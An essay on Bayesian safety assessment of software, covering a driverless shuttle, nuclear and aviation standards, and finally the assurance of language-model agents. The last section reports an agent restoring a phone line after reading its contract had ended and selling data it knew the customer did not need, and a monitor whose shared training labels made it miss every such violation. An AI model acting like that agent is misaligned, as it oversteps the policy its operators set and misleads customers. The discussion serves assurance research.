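The operator may also want to know how likely the shuttle is to get through its next 1,000 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad solved this problem in general. With the same 90% belief and 2,663 passes, the probability is at least 89.4%. The prior that gives this lower bound puts the remaining 10% on a pfd of about 0.00043, which is low enough that the shuttle could plausibly pass the tests but high enough to add noticeably to the risk of a later failure.

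But a pfd of 0.00043 satisfies the claim of 0.001, so an assessor who reused this prior to check it would have 100% confidence in the claim before running any tests. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the worst for one measure gives optimistic results for another, and Salako and Muhammad make the same point about changing the evidence or the statistical model. An assessor therefore can't assume that a prior that was conservative in one calculation will be conservative in another.

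### A ceiling that more tests cannot raise

The formula assumes that an unsafe shuttle eventually fails a test and that the oracle detects the failure. Suppose the 90% came from a proof that uses the same written requirement as the oracle, and there is a 2% chance that this requirement is wrong in a way that makes the shuttle unsafe. If it is wrong in that way, the oracle would pass every run, including those in which the shuttle hits the person lying on the road.

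If the requirement is wrong in this way, every test is certain to pass. No other explanation can make that result more likely, so passing tests can't reduce the probability of this error below 2%. Confidence in the claim therefore can't exceed 98%, whether 4,602 tests pass or four million.

The guaranteed figure is lower still. The 2% comes out of the 10% that the assessor had set aside for a shuttle that misses its target. With *u* for this share, the formula becomes

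$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta-u)(1-b)^n+u}$$

The last term in the denominator does not shrink as *n* grows. For the shuttle, the result rises from 90% to a peak of 96.6% after about 3,600 passes, then falls to 96.5% after 4,602 and 86% after 20,000. As in the network model, a long clean run raises suspicion of the oracle, because even a shuttle with a pfd of 0.0001 has only a 14% chance of passing 20,000 demands. If the assessor could justify 90% confidence that the pfd is exactly zero, the result would level off at 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%, instead of declining.

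An assessor who overlooked the shared requirement would have reported 99.8% after the 4,602 passes. The chance of such an error would have to be below about 0.5% to guarantee 99% with any number of tests.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Verification can also support a system through its design. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A does a lot and is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults, while channel B is so simple that it may have none.

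The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a pfd no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. A shuttle could be arranged similarly, with a small controller that applies the brakes whenever a laser scanner detects anything within a fixed distance.

Multiplying the pfds of two fallible channels ignores that some demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the pfd of channel A, *p*ₐ, by the probability that channel B is imperfect, *p*ᵦ. They call a channel perfect if it has no design fault that could ever cause a failure that matters for safety. They leave random hardware failures aside.

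The pair can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails on every demand on which A fails. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fact about the whole channel, settled before any demand arrives. If *p*ₐ is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand, so

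$$P(\text{both channels fail}) \le p_a \times p_b$$

Hard demands no longer matter, because we have already assumed, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails on every demand where A fails. The step requires perfection, which a valid proof does not guarantee because the specification could be wrong.

Nobody knows *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, so an assessor has to estimate them, which reintroduces dependence. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers did or did not understand the requirements. If they did, *p*ₐ is 0.0001 and *p*ᵦ is 1%; if they did not, *p*ₐ is 0.0019 and *p*ᵦ is 19%. The averages are 0.001 and 10%, and their product is 0.0001. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging, which gives 0.00018. A follow-up by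 Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, starts from this dependence between beliefs and deals with a channel B that is only "quasi-perfect".

Littlewood and Rushby handle it by collecting everything the channels could share, such as a misread requirement, into one probability *C*. They assume that if a shared fault exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound is then

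$$C + (1-C)\,P_a P_b$$

where *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared fault. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, *P*ₐ at 10⁻³ and *P*ᵦ at 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from *C*. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would only halve the total. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so *C* soon sets the limit.

This treatment is too crude for the shuttle if both channels follow the same faulty requirement. A 2% chance of a shared error would give a bound of 2%, because the formula assumes that the shuttle would then fail to stop on every demand. If the error affected only one demand in a hundred, it would contribute 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. That is still 20 times the figure for the separate faults, which is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001.

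Littlewood and Povyakalo give a second rule, which needs no estimate of *C*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*ₐ is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*ᵦ is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This holds under any dependence between the beliefs, but it does not limit the pfd in the remaining 15% of cases.

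An incident on an Airbus A340 shows how a separate monitor can fail to help. In February 2005, two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. Another unit independently checked the fuel levels and could give a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer had disabled both the pumps and the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check safety properties of the whole system, such as the fuel in each tank, rather than the detailed requirements of the component it watches.

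A second channel also adds a risk, because it can act when it isn't needed. A shuttle that brakes hard for a plastic bag may throw a standing passenger to the floor. Littlewood and Rushby include the rate and consequences of these false alarms in the total risk, so designers can see whether the extra channel is worth having.

### Test runs that are not independent

Every calculation so far, except the one for a blind oracle, has treated the test runs as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace that assumption with a simple Markov model, in which the result of each run depends only on the result of the run before. The model has two quantities, the pfd *x* and the chance λ that a failure follows a failure. For the overall failure rate to stay at *x*, the chance that a failure follows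 a pass must be

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}$$

If λ equals *x*, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, with long stretches of passes between them. The shuttle's scenario generator could produce this pattern if it worked through its 50 basic scenes one after another, since a shuttle that fails in one version of a scene will probably fail in the next version.

A shuttle with a pfd of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing 4,602 runs in a row if the runs are independent. If λ is 0.5, failures come in clusters of two on average and the chance rises to 10%. If λ is 1, every run repeats the result of the first, so the shuttle has a 99.9% chance of passing all 4,602, and even a million runs would provide no more evidence than one.

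An assessor rarely knows λ, but may be able to say how likely it is that the runs are positively correlated. CBI then assumes that, if they are, the pfd is just above the limit and λ is 1, which is the worst case. The result is almost the same as for the wrong requirement. A 2% chance of correlated runs would limit the shuttle's guaranteed confidence to the same peak of 96.6%, followed by the same decline. Salako and Zhao proved, for the priors in this paper, that any chance of positive correlation drives the guaranteed confidence to zero as passes accumulate.

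This result concerns the worst prior, under which further passes increasingly support explanations the assessor has not excluded. It doesn't mean that each extra pass makes the shuttle more dangerous. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be easy and an oracle that misses failures, the same suspicion that arose in the network model.

#### When the assumption is harmless

Assuming independence makes little difference early in a test campaign. In one comparison, Salako and Zhao gave three assessors 60%, 63% and 83% prior confidence in a pfd below 0.0001, and gave each assessor a 5% chance of positive correlation and a 5% chance of negative correlation. At first, the assessors' guaranteed confidence was almost the same as under independence. It diverged as more tests passed, and diverged latest for the assessor with the highest prior confidence. Negative correlation, in which one failure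 makes another less likely, had no visible effect when there were no failures.

The assumption is also easier to defend for a reactor protection system than for a vehicle in a snowstorm. The protection system meets demands rarely, and both the software and its surroundings have time to return to normal in between, whereas the vehicle meets one difficult demand after another.

#### When it is dangerously optimistic

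*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who can state only a target and their prior confidence in it, and to test results that include failures. In one example, the software passes 100,000 tests and the target pfd is 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, they can claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.000047. If they allow a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, which is more than 2,000 times higher and useless for any safety purpose.

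The bound jumps so far because perfectly correlated runs all pass with probability 1 − *x*. That probability is close to 1 whether the pfd is 0.0001 or 0.01, so the data can't rule out either. An assessor whose doubt is slightly below the critical level would see no sign of the jump, which is a good reason to try several levels of doubt.

The method gives much less pessimistic results when the system might be fault-free. In an example based on a reactor protection system, the assessor starts with 70% confidence that the system has no faults. The guaranteed confidence then rises steadily and levels off, because a fault-free system is as good an explanation for an endless run of passes as correlated tests are. Salako and Zhao rule out the belief that a system might be fault-free for software that relies on machine learning, such as a driverless car's.

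#### When testing is futile

Testing cannot help an assessor who thinks positive correlation between runs is at least as likely as the system missing its target, because the worst prior then attributes every unsafe case to correlated runs. For the shuttle, with its 10% doubt about the target, this would happen if the chance of correlation reached 10%. Even if the assessor hoped the system was fault-free, confidence would barely change.

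A few isolated failures followed by a long series of passes show that the runs are not perfectly correlated, and guaranteed confidence can then approach 100%, though only after far more testing. But if the assessor thought positive correlation at least as likely as meeting the target, isolated failures reduce guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later passes restore it. Clustered failures have the same effect if the assessor thought negative correlation at least as likely as meeting the target. Salako and Zhao advise assessors with either belief to find stronger evidence before testing.

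The Markov model is the simplest that allows for dependence. It assumes that each run depends only on the one before it and uses a single λ for the whole campaign, so it can't represent a shuttle whose failures cluster only in winter. It also links the clustering of passes to the clustering of failures. An assessor can use the model to check whether a decision depends on assuming that runs are independent, but estimating how correlated they are would need details of the scenes and their order.

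### Logs that mix misses with false alarms

A field log may record that a system made an error but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this for a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a vehicle's planned movement or intervene. The monitor can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. They bounded the total probability of error per decision, first with a log that separates the two kinds of error and then with one that gives only their sum.

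Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total is no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence in some looser bound. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, the two logs lead to the same result. After one mistake, they can lead to very different ones. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further correct decisions the assessor would need to see in order to regain 95% confidence in the bound:

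| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One error of unknown kind | Roughly 10¹⁰ |
| The kind of error, and that neither kind can be rarer than 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
| The kind of error, but only a minimum for the two kinds together | No number is enough |

The first two figures are for a monitor that had made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before its mistake.

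To explain the last row, suppose the one mistake was a false alarm. A monitor could meet its target by missing a few hazards and never raising a false alarm, and the assessor has no prior evidence against this. The worst prior therefore puts the entire 90% on such a monitor. A single false alarm rules that monitor out, and the 90% is lost. If the log records only "one error", the mistake could have been a miss, which that monitor can make, so the assessor keeps some confidence only because the log omits the type of error.

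The assessor with the coarse log used the worst prior, as CBI requires, and was still too optimistic, because CBI's guarantee of conservatism applies only to the evidence that enters the calculation. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier study by Popov with a similar result, in which a CBI analysis that left out a vehicle's operating modes was not always more cautious than a Bayesian model that included them.

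The thousandfold difference between the first two rows is an extreme case, because after so many correct decisions the bound is within 1% of the target. A bound 100 times looser than the target takes only about 69 million correct decisions to establish. In that case, their formulas give about 1.4 billion further decisions with the coarse log and 1.5 billion with the detailed one. An assessor therefore loses little by using the detailed log if there is a comfortable margin between claim and target and a defensible minimum for each kind of error. Without those minimums, the problem arises at any margin.

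If the records no longer show whether each error was a miss or a false alarm, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. Two such errors could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each, so the assessor does three calculations. The reported confidence is conservative, but it may be zero.

Recording at the time whether an error was a miss or a false alarm is better, although it takes some work. A miss usually becomes obvious when the vehicle carries on into danger. A false alarm is harder to identify, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was unnecessary. To find out, someone has to replay the event without the intervention, as with the attendant's use of the stop button.

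The distinction matters even more for the shuttle, because its pfd counts only failures to stop. An entry such as "braking error, attendant took over" could describe either a needless stop, which is irrelevant to the claim, or a failure to stop for a pedestrian, so the operator should record which it was.

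## Choosing further evidence that fails for different reasons

The shuttle has passed 4,602 simulated demands, and the operator wants 99% confidence that its pfd is below 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees only 96.5% confidence, because there is a 2% chance that the proof and the test oracle share an error in the written requirement. The developers can spend their remaining money on more simulated tests or on a new kind of evidence.

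### What more of the same evidence buys

Another 4,602 simulated demands would be easy to run, since the simulator and the oracle already exist. But if the shuttle passed them all, the guaranteed confidence would fall to 94.7%, because a longer run without a reported failure would give more reason to suspect the oracle.

More tests are sometimes the right purchase, and a formula from Bloomfield and Littlewood shows when. Let *a* be the statistical doubt that remains if the assumptions behind the tests hold, and *p* the doubt about those assumptions. The doubt about the claim is then at most

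$$a(1-p)+p$$

More tests reduce *a* and leave *p* alone. A second testing leg with different assumptions reduces the other term. If both sets of assumptions are false with probability *r*, the limit becomes

$$a(1-r)+r$$

Bloomfield and Littlewood set *a* and *p* at 10%. One leg then gives 81% confidence. Adding a second leg raises this to 85.5% if *r* is 5% and to 89.1% if *r* is 1%. If the two sets of assumptions are always false together, the second leg adds no confidence.

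By the same formula, doubling the tests in the first leg would also give 89.1%, because it cuts *a* from 10% to 1%. Further testing in that leg can never raise confidence above 90%, whereas two legs with twice the tests in each and an *r* of 1% give 98%. So it makes sense to add tests until the statistical doubt falls below the doubt about assumptions, and then to add different evidence. The shuttle is well past that point, since the requirement accounts for 3.4 percentage points of the 3.5% doubt that remains under the worst prior.

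### Evidence that could expose the error

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues show where this doubt belongs in the argument. A developer who replaces the claim "the shuttle is safe" with "the shuttle meets its requirements" needs a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The simulator tests support the claim that the shuttle meets its requirement but not the side claim, because the oracle takes the requirement as given.

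An independent hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the shuttle could cause harm, would support it. A team that has never seen the requirement could study accident records, walk the route and interview local bus drivers, then list everything the shuttle might hit. Comparing the requirement with this list would show what it leaves out. Suppose the team has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous omission if there is one. If it finds none, the 2% doubt falls to about 0.4%, and the guaranteed confidence rises to 99.2% without new tests. To reach 99%, the team's chance of finding an omission must be at least 75%.

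The comparison also gives a rough check on the 80%. If the team's list includes 40 of the 50 kinds of obstacle already in the requirement, the team found 80% of the known ones. This probably overstates the share of omitted obstacles it would find, since an obstacle missing from the requirement is likely to be harder to think of than one included in it. If the team finds an omission, which repeating the old tests could never reveal, the developers can correct the requirement and the shuttle before anyone gets hurt.

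The developers could also switch to an oracle that fails any run in which the shuttle touches something, rather than one that compares each run with the requirement. The new oracle needs no definition of an obstacle, although someone would have to exclude harmless contacts with leaves and plastic bags. The developers can apply it to the recordings of the 4,602 runs. If the simulated demands include the missing kinds of obstacle as often as real use does, and the recordings still show no collision, the guaranteed confidence rises to 99.8%. But if the scenario generator took its list of obstacles from the same requirement, no recording includes a person lying on the road, and the confidence stays the same. If the two cases are equally likely, the guaranteed confidence is 98.1%.

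Real outcomes can serve as an oracle too. Salako and Muhammad describe judging a vehicle's safety monitor by a rule that is fixed in advance and independent of the monitor's output. They cite a study that compared the predicted movements of other road users with their actual paths. In a large American field trial of connected vehicles, analysts reviewed video and sensor data, recorded ten times a second, to separate valid alerts from false and missed ones. Continuous video would also help with the shuttle, because a person watching it could spot obstacles missing from the shuttle's log.

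### Ranking the options

To compare options, the assessor needs three estimates for each: the shared doubt *u* that it addresses, the chance *c* that it would expose the error if there is one, and its cost *k*. The doubt removed per unit of cost is roughly

$$\frac{u \times c}{k}$$

The table applies this to the 2% doubt about the requirement. The costs and chances are invented, and the last column assumes the new work finds nothing wrong.

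| Option | Chance of exposing the error | Cost in working days | Doubt removed (percentage points) | Removed per 10 days | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another 4,602 tests with the old oracle | 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 94.7% |
| Repeat the proof with a different tool | 0% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Check the recordings for collisions | 50% | 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 98.1% |
| Independent hazard analysis | 80% | 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 99.2% |

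Checking the recordings gains the most per day of work, but only the hazard analysis reaches 99% by itself. A developer who always chose the largest gain per day first would end up doing both. That may still be worthwhile. If the two methods miss errors independently, doing both gives 99.5%, and the hazard analysis needs only about a 51% chance of finding an omission, instead of 75%, for the total to reach 99%. Five more days of work make the decision depend much less on a guess about that chance. At worst, every omission that the hazard analysis misses is also absent from the recordings, and the result stays at 99.2%.

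Because options can overlap in this way, the assessor should recalculate the ranking after obtaining each new piece of evidence. The assessor should also check how much the guesses would have to change to alter the order. Here the hazard analysis would have to take less than eight days to rank above the check of the recordings.

The requirement is only one of the shuttle's shared causes. Repeating the proof with a different tool scores zero here but would be useful if the main worry were a fault in the proof checker. The sensor model affects both the proof and the simulator tests, and a hazard analysis would not validate it. Test-track trials could, if the developers placed real objects, including a dummy lying down, in front of the real camera and counted any contact as a failure. Such trials could expose errors in both the sensor model and the requirement, so the assessor should add *u*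 × *c* for the two before dividing by the cost.

### What regulators and standards ask for

#### Nuclear power in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two kinds of support for safety software, which its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls production excellence and independent confidence building. For production excellence, the developer shows that it followed accepted standards, managed quality and tested every function. For independent confidence building, a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, its development and the test programme.

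Independence here means different people and, wherever reasonably practicable, different methods. Sometimes a different tool is enough. If a developer uses static analysis to make up for a weakness in its production process, the independent team can use static analysis again, provided it is suitably different. ONR suggests using another tool as one way to do this. A second tool would not help with the shuttle's requirement, because both tools could check the code against the same mistaken document. But ONR also wants the independent team to examine whether the specification is adequate, which could identify the case of the person lying on the road.

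If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the developer has to correct them, search for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. Faults found by the second leg therefore can, and should, reduce confidence in the first.

ONR leaves the scope and rigour of the checks to judgement, guided by international standards. It highly recommends statistical testing, and it considers 0.0001 the lowest pfd anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. If a developer needs a lower figure and wants to multiply the pfds of two systems, ONR normally expects one of them to be simple hardware. This is because ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems won't tend to fail on the same demands.

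#### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear policy focuses mainly on diverse equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worries that one hidden design defect could disable all the redundant parts of a digital control system at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lists identical requirements, identical software and unnoticed interactions among the things that make this possible.

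An applicant can rule out such a failure by showing that the system contains enough diversity. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function by itself. The parts must not share power supplies, memory, engineering and maintenance tools, or other resources if a fault in them could disable the parts together. Alternatively, the applicant can test every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. This might be feasible for a simple device, but not for a shuttle that relies on a camera.

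The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires a diverse means of protection if the failure would contribute significantly to risk and other measures are inadequate. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable that protection too, and how unlikely is a matter of judgement. A published method exists for scoring diversity, but the NRC warns against relying on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

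For less critical systems, the NRC accepts an argument that combines evidence from the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. Good operating experience can sometimes make up for uncertainty about the other two. The NRC considers this kind of argument too weak for systems of high safety significance.

The American rules may soon change because an executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to completely revise its regulations and guidance, according to the agency's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). Reliability data are also still being assembled. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, searched two collections of nuclear industry event reports and recommend that the NRC consider including digital failures in its regular data collection. Better records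 could eventually support an estimate of the common-cause fraction for failures of digital equipment, but not for failures of the evidence about that equipment.

#### Defence and aviation

The 1997 issue of the British defence standard 00-55, which the Ministry of Defence has since replaced, pairs proof with statistical testing, so independence comes from using different methods. The shuttle's developers took the same approach, and it did not prevent the shared requirement. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe arguments in which only the people differ, with separate teams analysing the same evidence without communicating. This could catch a mistake in the analysis, but any error in the evidence would reach both teams.

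DO-178C is the main guidance on software in civil aviation. It requires some checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it, though a tool may do part of this work. The more critical the software, the more of the checks have to be independent. A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets a proof replace some reviews and tests if the developer can justify the method and its assumptions, but some tests on the target computer remain necessary. Under DO-333, proof is therefore largely a substitute for testing, whereas the old defence standard called for both. An assessor has to judge whether the formal model represents the software and its environment well enough.

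#### Cars

ISO 26262, one of the main car standards that Salako and Muhammad summarise, deals with harm from faulty electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the rating determines how rigorous and independent the development and assurance work must be. It also includes dependent-failure analysis, in which engineers look for single causes that could disable several components and for failures that spread from one component to another. Like the American nuclear policy, this analysis covers the parts of the system, not the evidence for its safety.

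The case of the person lying on the road falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, because nothing in the shuttle has broken and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components and offers guidance on building a convincing safety argument for them. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence in an autonomous vehicle's safety case. It calls for independent assessment and sets monitoring duties, but lets the developer choose the mix of evidence.

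| Source | What has to be independent | What developers must show | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | People, and methods or tools where practicable | Sound development and a searching check of the finished product | How much checking is enough |
| NRC | Equipment, including its shared resources and tools | That a common-cause failure is prevented, tolerable or a small risk | How different the equipment must be |
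| Defence Standard 00-55 (1997) | Method | A logical proof and a statistical result | How much confidence the two give together |
| DO-178C and DO-333 | The person who verifies | That each verification objective is met and any proof method is sound | Whether the formal model is faithful |
| ISO 26262 | Components, and the people who review the work | That no plausible single cause defeats parts treated as independent | Which causes are plausible |
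| ISO/PAS 8800 | As in ISO 26262, adapted to AI | A convincing safety argument for the AI component | Which evidence suits the component |
| UL 4600 | The assessor | A safety case that stands up to assessment | The mix of evidence |

An inspector can check more easily whether two teams use different people, methods and tools than whether they rely on different ideas. An organisation chart shows that the teams have different managers, but not that both took their definition of an obstacle from the same paragraph. The shuttle's assessor should therefore trace each new item of evidence back to its source documents before treating it as independent, whichever standard applies.

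### The case against diverse evidence

Safety evidence already takes a lot of effort and time to produce. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a system on the RER railway in Paris with about 20,000 lines of code, for which safety assurance took 100 person-years. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long the most critical kind of reactor safety system should run on site before active commissioning. Making evidence deliberately different can add to this work, because a leg that has to avoid the other's assumptions has fewer assumptions to rely on and may need more data to give the same confidence.

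Regulators take cost and risk into account. In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for permission to consider designs with no diverse automatic backup if a risk analysis supported this (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The NRC approved the request with changes the following year. This reasonably answers the objection about cost, because it reserves expensive measures for failures that matter. The shuttle's table supports a similar answer. The option that takes the least work removes none of the shared doubt, so the time it saves is no reason to choose it, and checking the recordings takes only five days.

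A more worrying objection is that developers can use a weak second leg to excuse a weak first one. A developer with thin test results might add a hasty review, call the two independent and multiply the doubts about each to get a smaller figure. ONR allows a stronger leg to reduce what it asks of the other, but insists that both be sound. It also requires work that compensates for a weakness in production to be suitably different from any independent check that uses the same technique, so that the same analysis can't count twice. The combined pfd claimed for several low-integrity control systems may be no better than about 0.1, however many there are.

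The shuttle's assessor could similarly set a minimum standard for each leg before combining them, and give no credit to a leg that falls short. Without evidence about dependence, the weaker leg already gets no credit under the Fréchet bound.

Seeking diverse evidence also sometimes draws effort away from a better method. Suppose the shuttle had passed only 1,000 demands and the doubt about its requirement were 0.1% instead of 2%. The guaranteed confidence would be 95.6%. A hazard analysis that found nothing would raise it to 95.7%, while another 2,000 passes would raise it to 99.1%. The developers should then keep testing, even if an assessor would prefer a more varied safety case.

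How specific the second leg should be depends on what the developers know about the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that two broad, similar legs may be best when nobody knows how an argument might fail, in the hope that diversity helps in general. If the weakness is known, a small leg designed to cover it could be enough. The shuttle's developers know the weakness in their first leg, so 20 days on a hazard analysis makes more sense than a complete second set of proofs and tests. A team that doesn't know its weakness could start with what Bloomfield and colleagues call a counter-case, the best argument people can build that the system is unsafe. The second leg could then address the parts of that argument that are hardest to answer.

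## Pooling evidence about language models and agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools. An assessor can treat the evidence about an agent much like the evidence about the shuttle, but each kind of evidence has a different weakness. A proof can cover the software around the model, such as a program that checks each action before carrying it out, but not the model's behaviour, which has no complete specification. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers also use language models to grade the answers and to monitor the agent for misbehaviour, so the agent, its test oracle and its monitor may all make the same mistakes.

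### Adding one checker at a time

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applied several checkers to 456 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of a phone company. The agent, an early 2025 model called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 114 tasks four times each.

| Checker | What it examines | Runs flagged | Running total |
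|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | The final outcome and any required actions | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | The whole log, against 19 rules from the company's policy | 338 | 391 |
| Support checker | Whether the agent's own readings justify a data sale or a claim to have fixed the fault | 117 | 401 |
| Monitor | The run so far, for signs that it will fail | 183 | 407 |
| Gate | Each attempt to restore a phone line, before it happens | 30 | 407 |

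In one run, the agent read that the contract for a line had ended, restored the line anyway, and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark required only the transfer, so it scored the run as a success, but the rule checker caught the forbidden restoration. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, told the customer there was plenty left, and sold them another gigabyte for $2. The sale broke no rule, because the policy required only that the agent check usage first. The support checker flagged it because the agent's readings contradicted the only reason for the sale.

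A run counts towards the total of 407 if it breaks any of the 19 rules, including rules about the order of routine checks, and four of the rules use information about the fault that the agent never saw. The total would therefore mean little to a customer as a failure rate. The 49 unflagged runs do not show good behaviour either, because each checker tests only for its own kind of failure.

The monitor and the benchmark both flagged 161 runs. If they had flagged runs independently, they would have agreed on far fewer:

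$$456 \times \frac{183}{456} \times \frac{231}{456} \approx 93$$

An assessor could easily mistake the extra agreement for confirmation. It arose because Huang had used the benchmark's verdicts as labels to train the monitor, which learned to predict what the benchmark penalises. The monitor flagged none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after its contract had ended, and the benchmark had passed 22 of those. Huang counts two sources that share labels as a single source.

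The rule checker and the benchmark agreed on 178 runs, close to the 171 expected by chance. They seem to detect different failures, so they are useful together for finding problems, but this doesn't show that their mistakes are independent. Huang also compared the rule checker with a second version, written separately from the same rules, and the two gave identical verdicts on every rule in every run. This agreement is good evidence against coding errors, but both versions would share any misreading of the policy.

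### A ledger of claims

Huang enters the results in a ledger. It resembles the shuttle's table of records, but it starts from what the system must do instead of from the evidence. Each entry names an obligation and a deployment, meaning a particular model with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and surroundings. The entry also fixes the kind of claim that would satisfy the obligation. An exact claim covers every possible run under stated assumptions, a suite claim covers only a named set of tests, and a risk claim limits the probability of a violation in a stated pattern of use. Some of Huang's entries, slightly simplified, are:

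| Obligation | Deployment | Kind of claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restore a line after reading that its contract has ended | With the gate | Exact | Established, if every call passes through the gate and the gate keeps the record |
| Never restore a line after reading that its contract has ended | Without the gate | Suite | Not established: 30 violations |
| Make at most one tool call per message | Without the gate | Suite | Established for the 456 runs |
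| Keep the risk of breaking any rule below a set limit | Without the gate | Risk | Unaddressed: no method measures it |
| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | Either | Exact | Unaddressed: no checker can see the true state of the contract |

The ledger lists the gate's guarantee separately from the test results because they concern different systems. Huang replayed recorded actions through the gate but did not let the agent continue after a refusal, so there is no evidence about how the agent with the gate would follow the other rules. A refusal might lead it to try something worse.

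Good benchmark scores can't replace the missing risk claim either. The probability that the agent breaks a rule has two parts:

$$P(\text{rule broken}) \le P(\text{benchmark fails the run}) + P(\text{rule broken, but benchmark passes the run})$$

Further benchmark runs improve the estimate of the first part only. The second part is large in Huang's data, since 160 of the 456 runs (35%) broke a rule and still passed.

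The ledger also records what a statistical result depends on. In 456 runs, four for each of 114 tasks, the agent never made more than one tool call per message. Runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so Huang counts the 114 tasks as the independent units. This gives 95% confidence that less than 2.6% of runs would include a message with more than one tool call. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower that bound to 0.66%.

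### Three models and a vote

Repeated runs are an even bigger problem for the hazard-statement system of Tunctürk and colleagues, which reads web pages of the European Chemicals Agency. They gave three models saved images of the pages for nine substances, ten times each, and had 267 results after excluding three server errors. A majority vote then decided whether to keep each hazard statement. Their estimates of the pfd, for a mix of 20% substances with one hazard statement and 80% with several, were:

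| System | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, the best model | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the models' separate results | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the votes themselves | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting was much better than relying on the worst model, but not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. On substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, while Gemini failed in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. If the two weaker models make the same mistake, they outvote the best one. A team deciding whether to add a vote should therefore compare it with the best single model, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend, not with the average.

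Shared causes can reduce the benefit further. When Tunctürk and colleagues varied the common-cause fraction from zero to one, the upper estimate for the vote rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This probably understates the danger, because they applied the fraction to the best model's failures, which are rare, and so left out causes that affect only the two weaker models. If all of Gemini's failures coincided with Qwen's and involved the same statements, the best model would be outvoted in about 10% of runs on these substances, compared with 4.4% if their failures were independent. All three models also read the same images, so they would all fail if an earlier stage had captured the wrong page.

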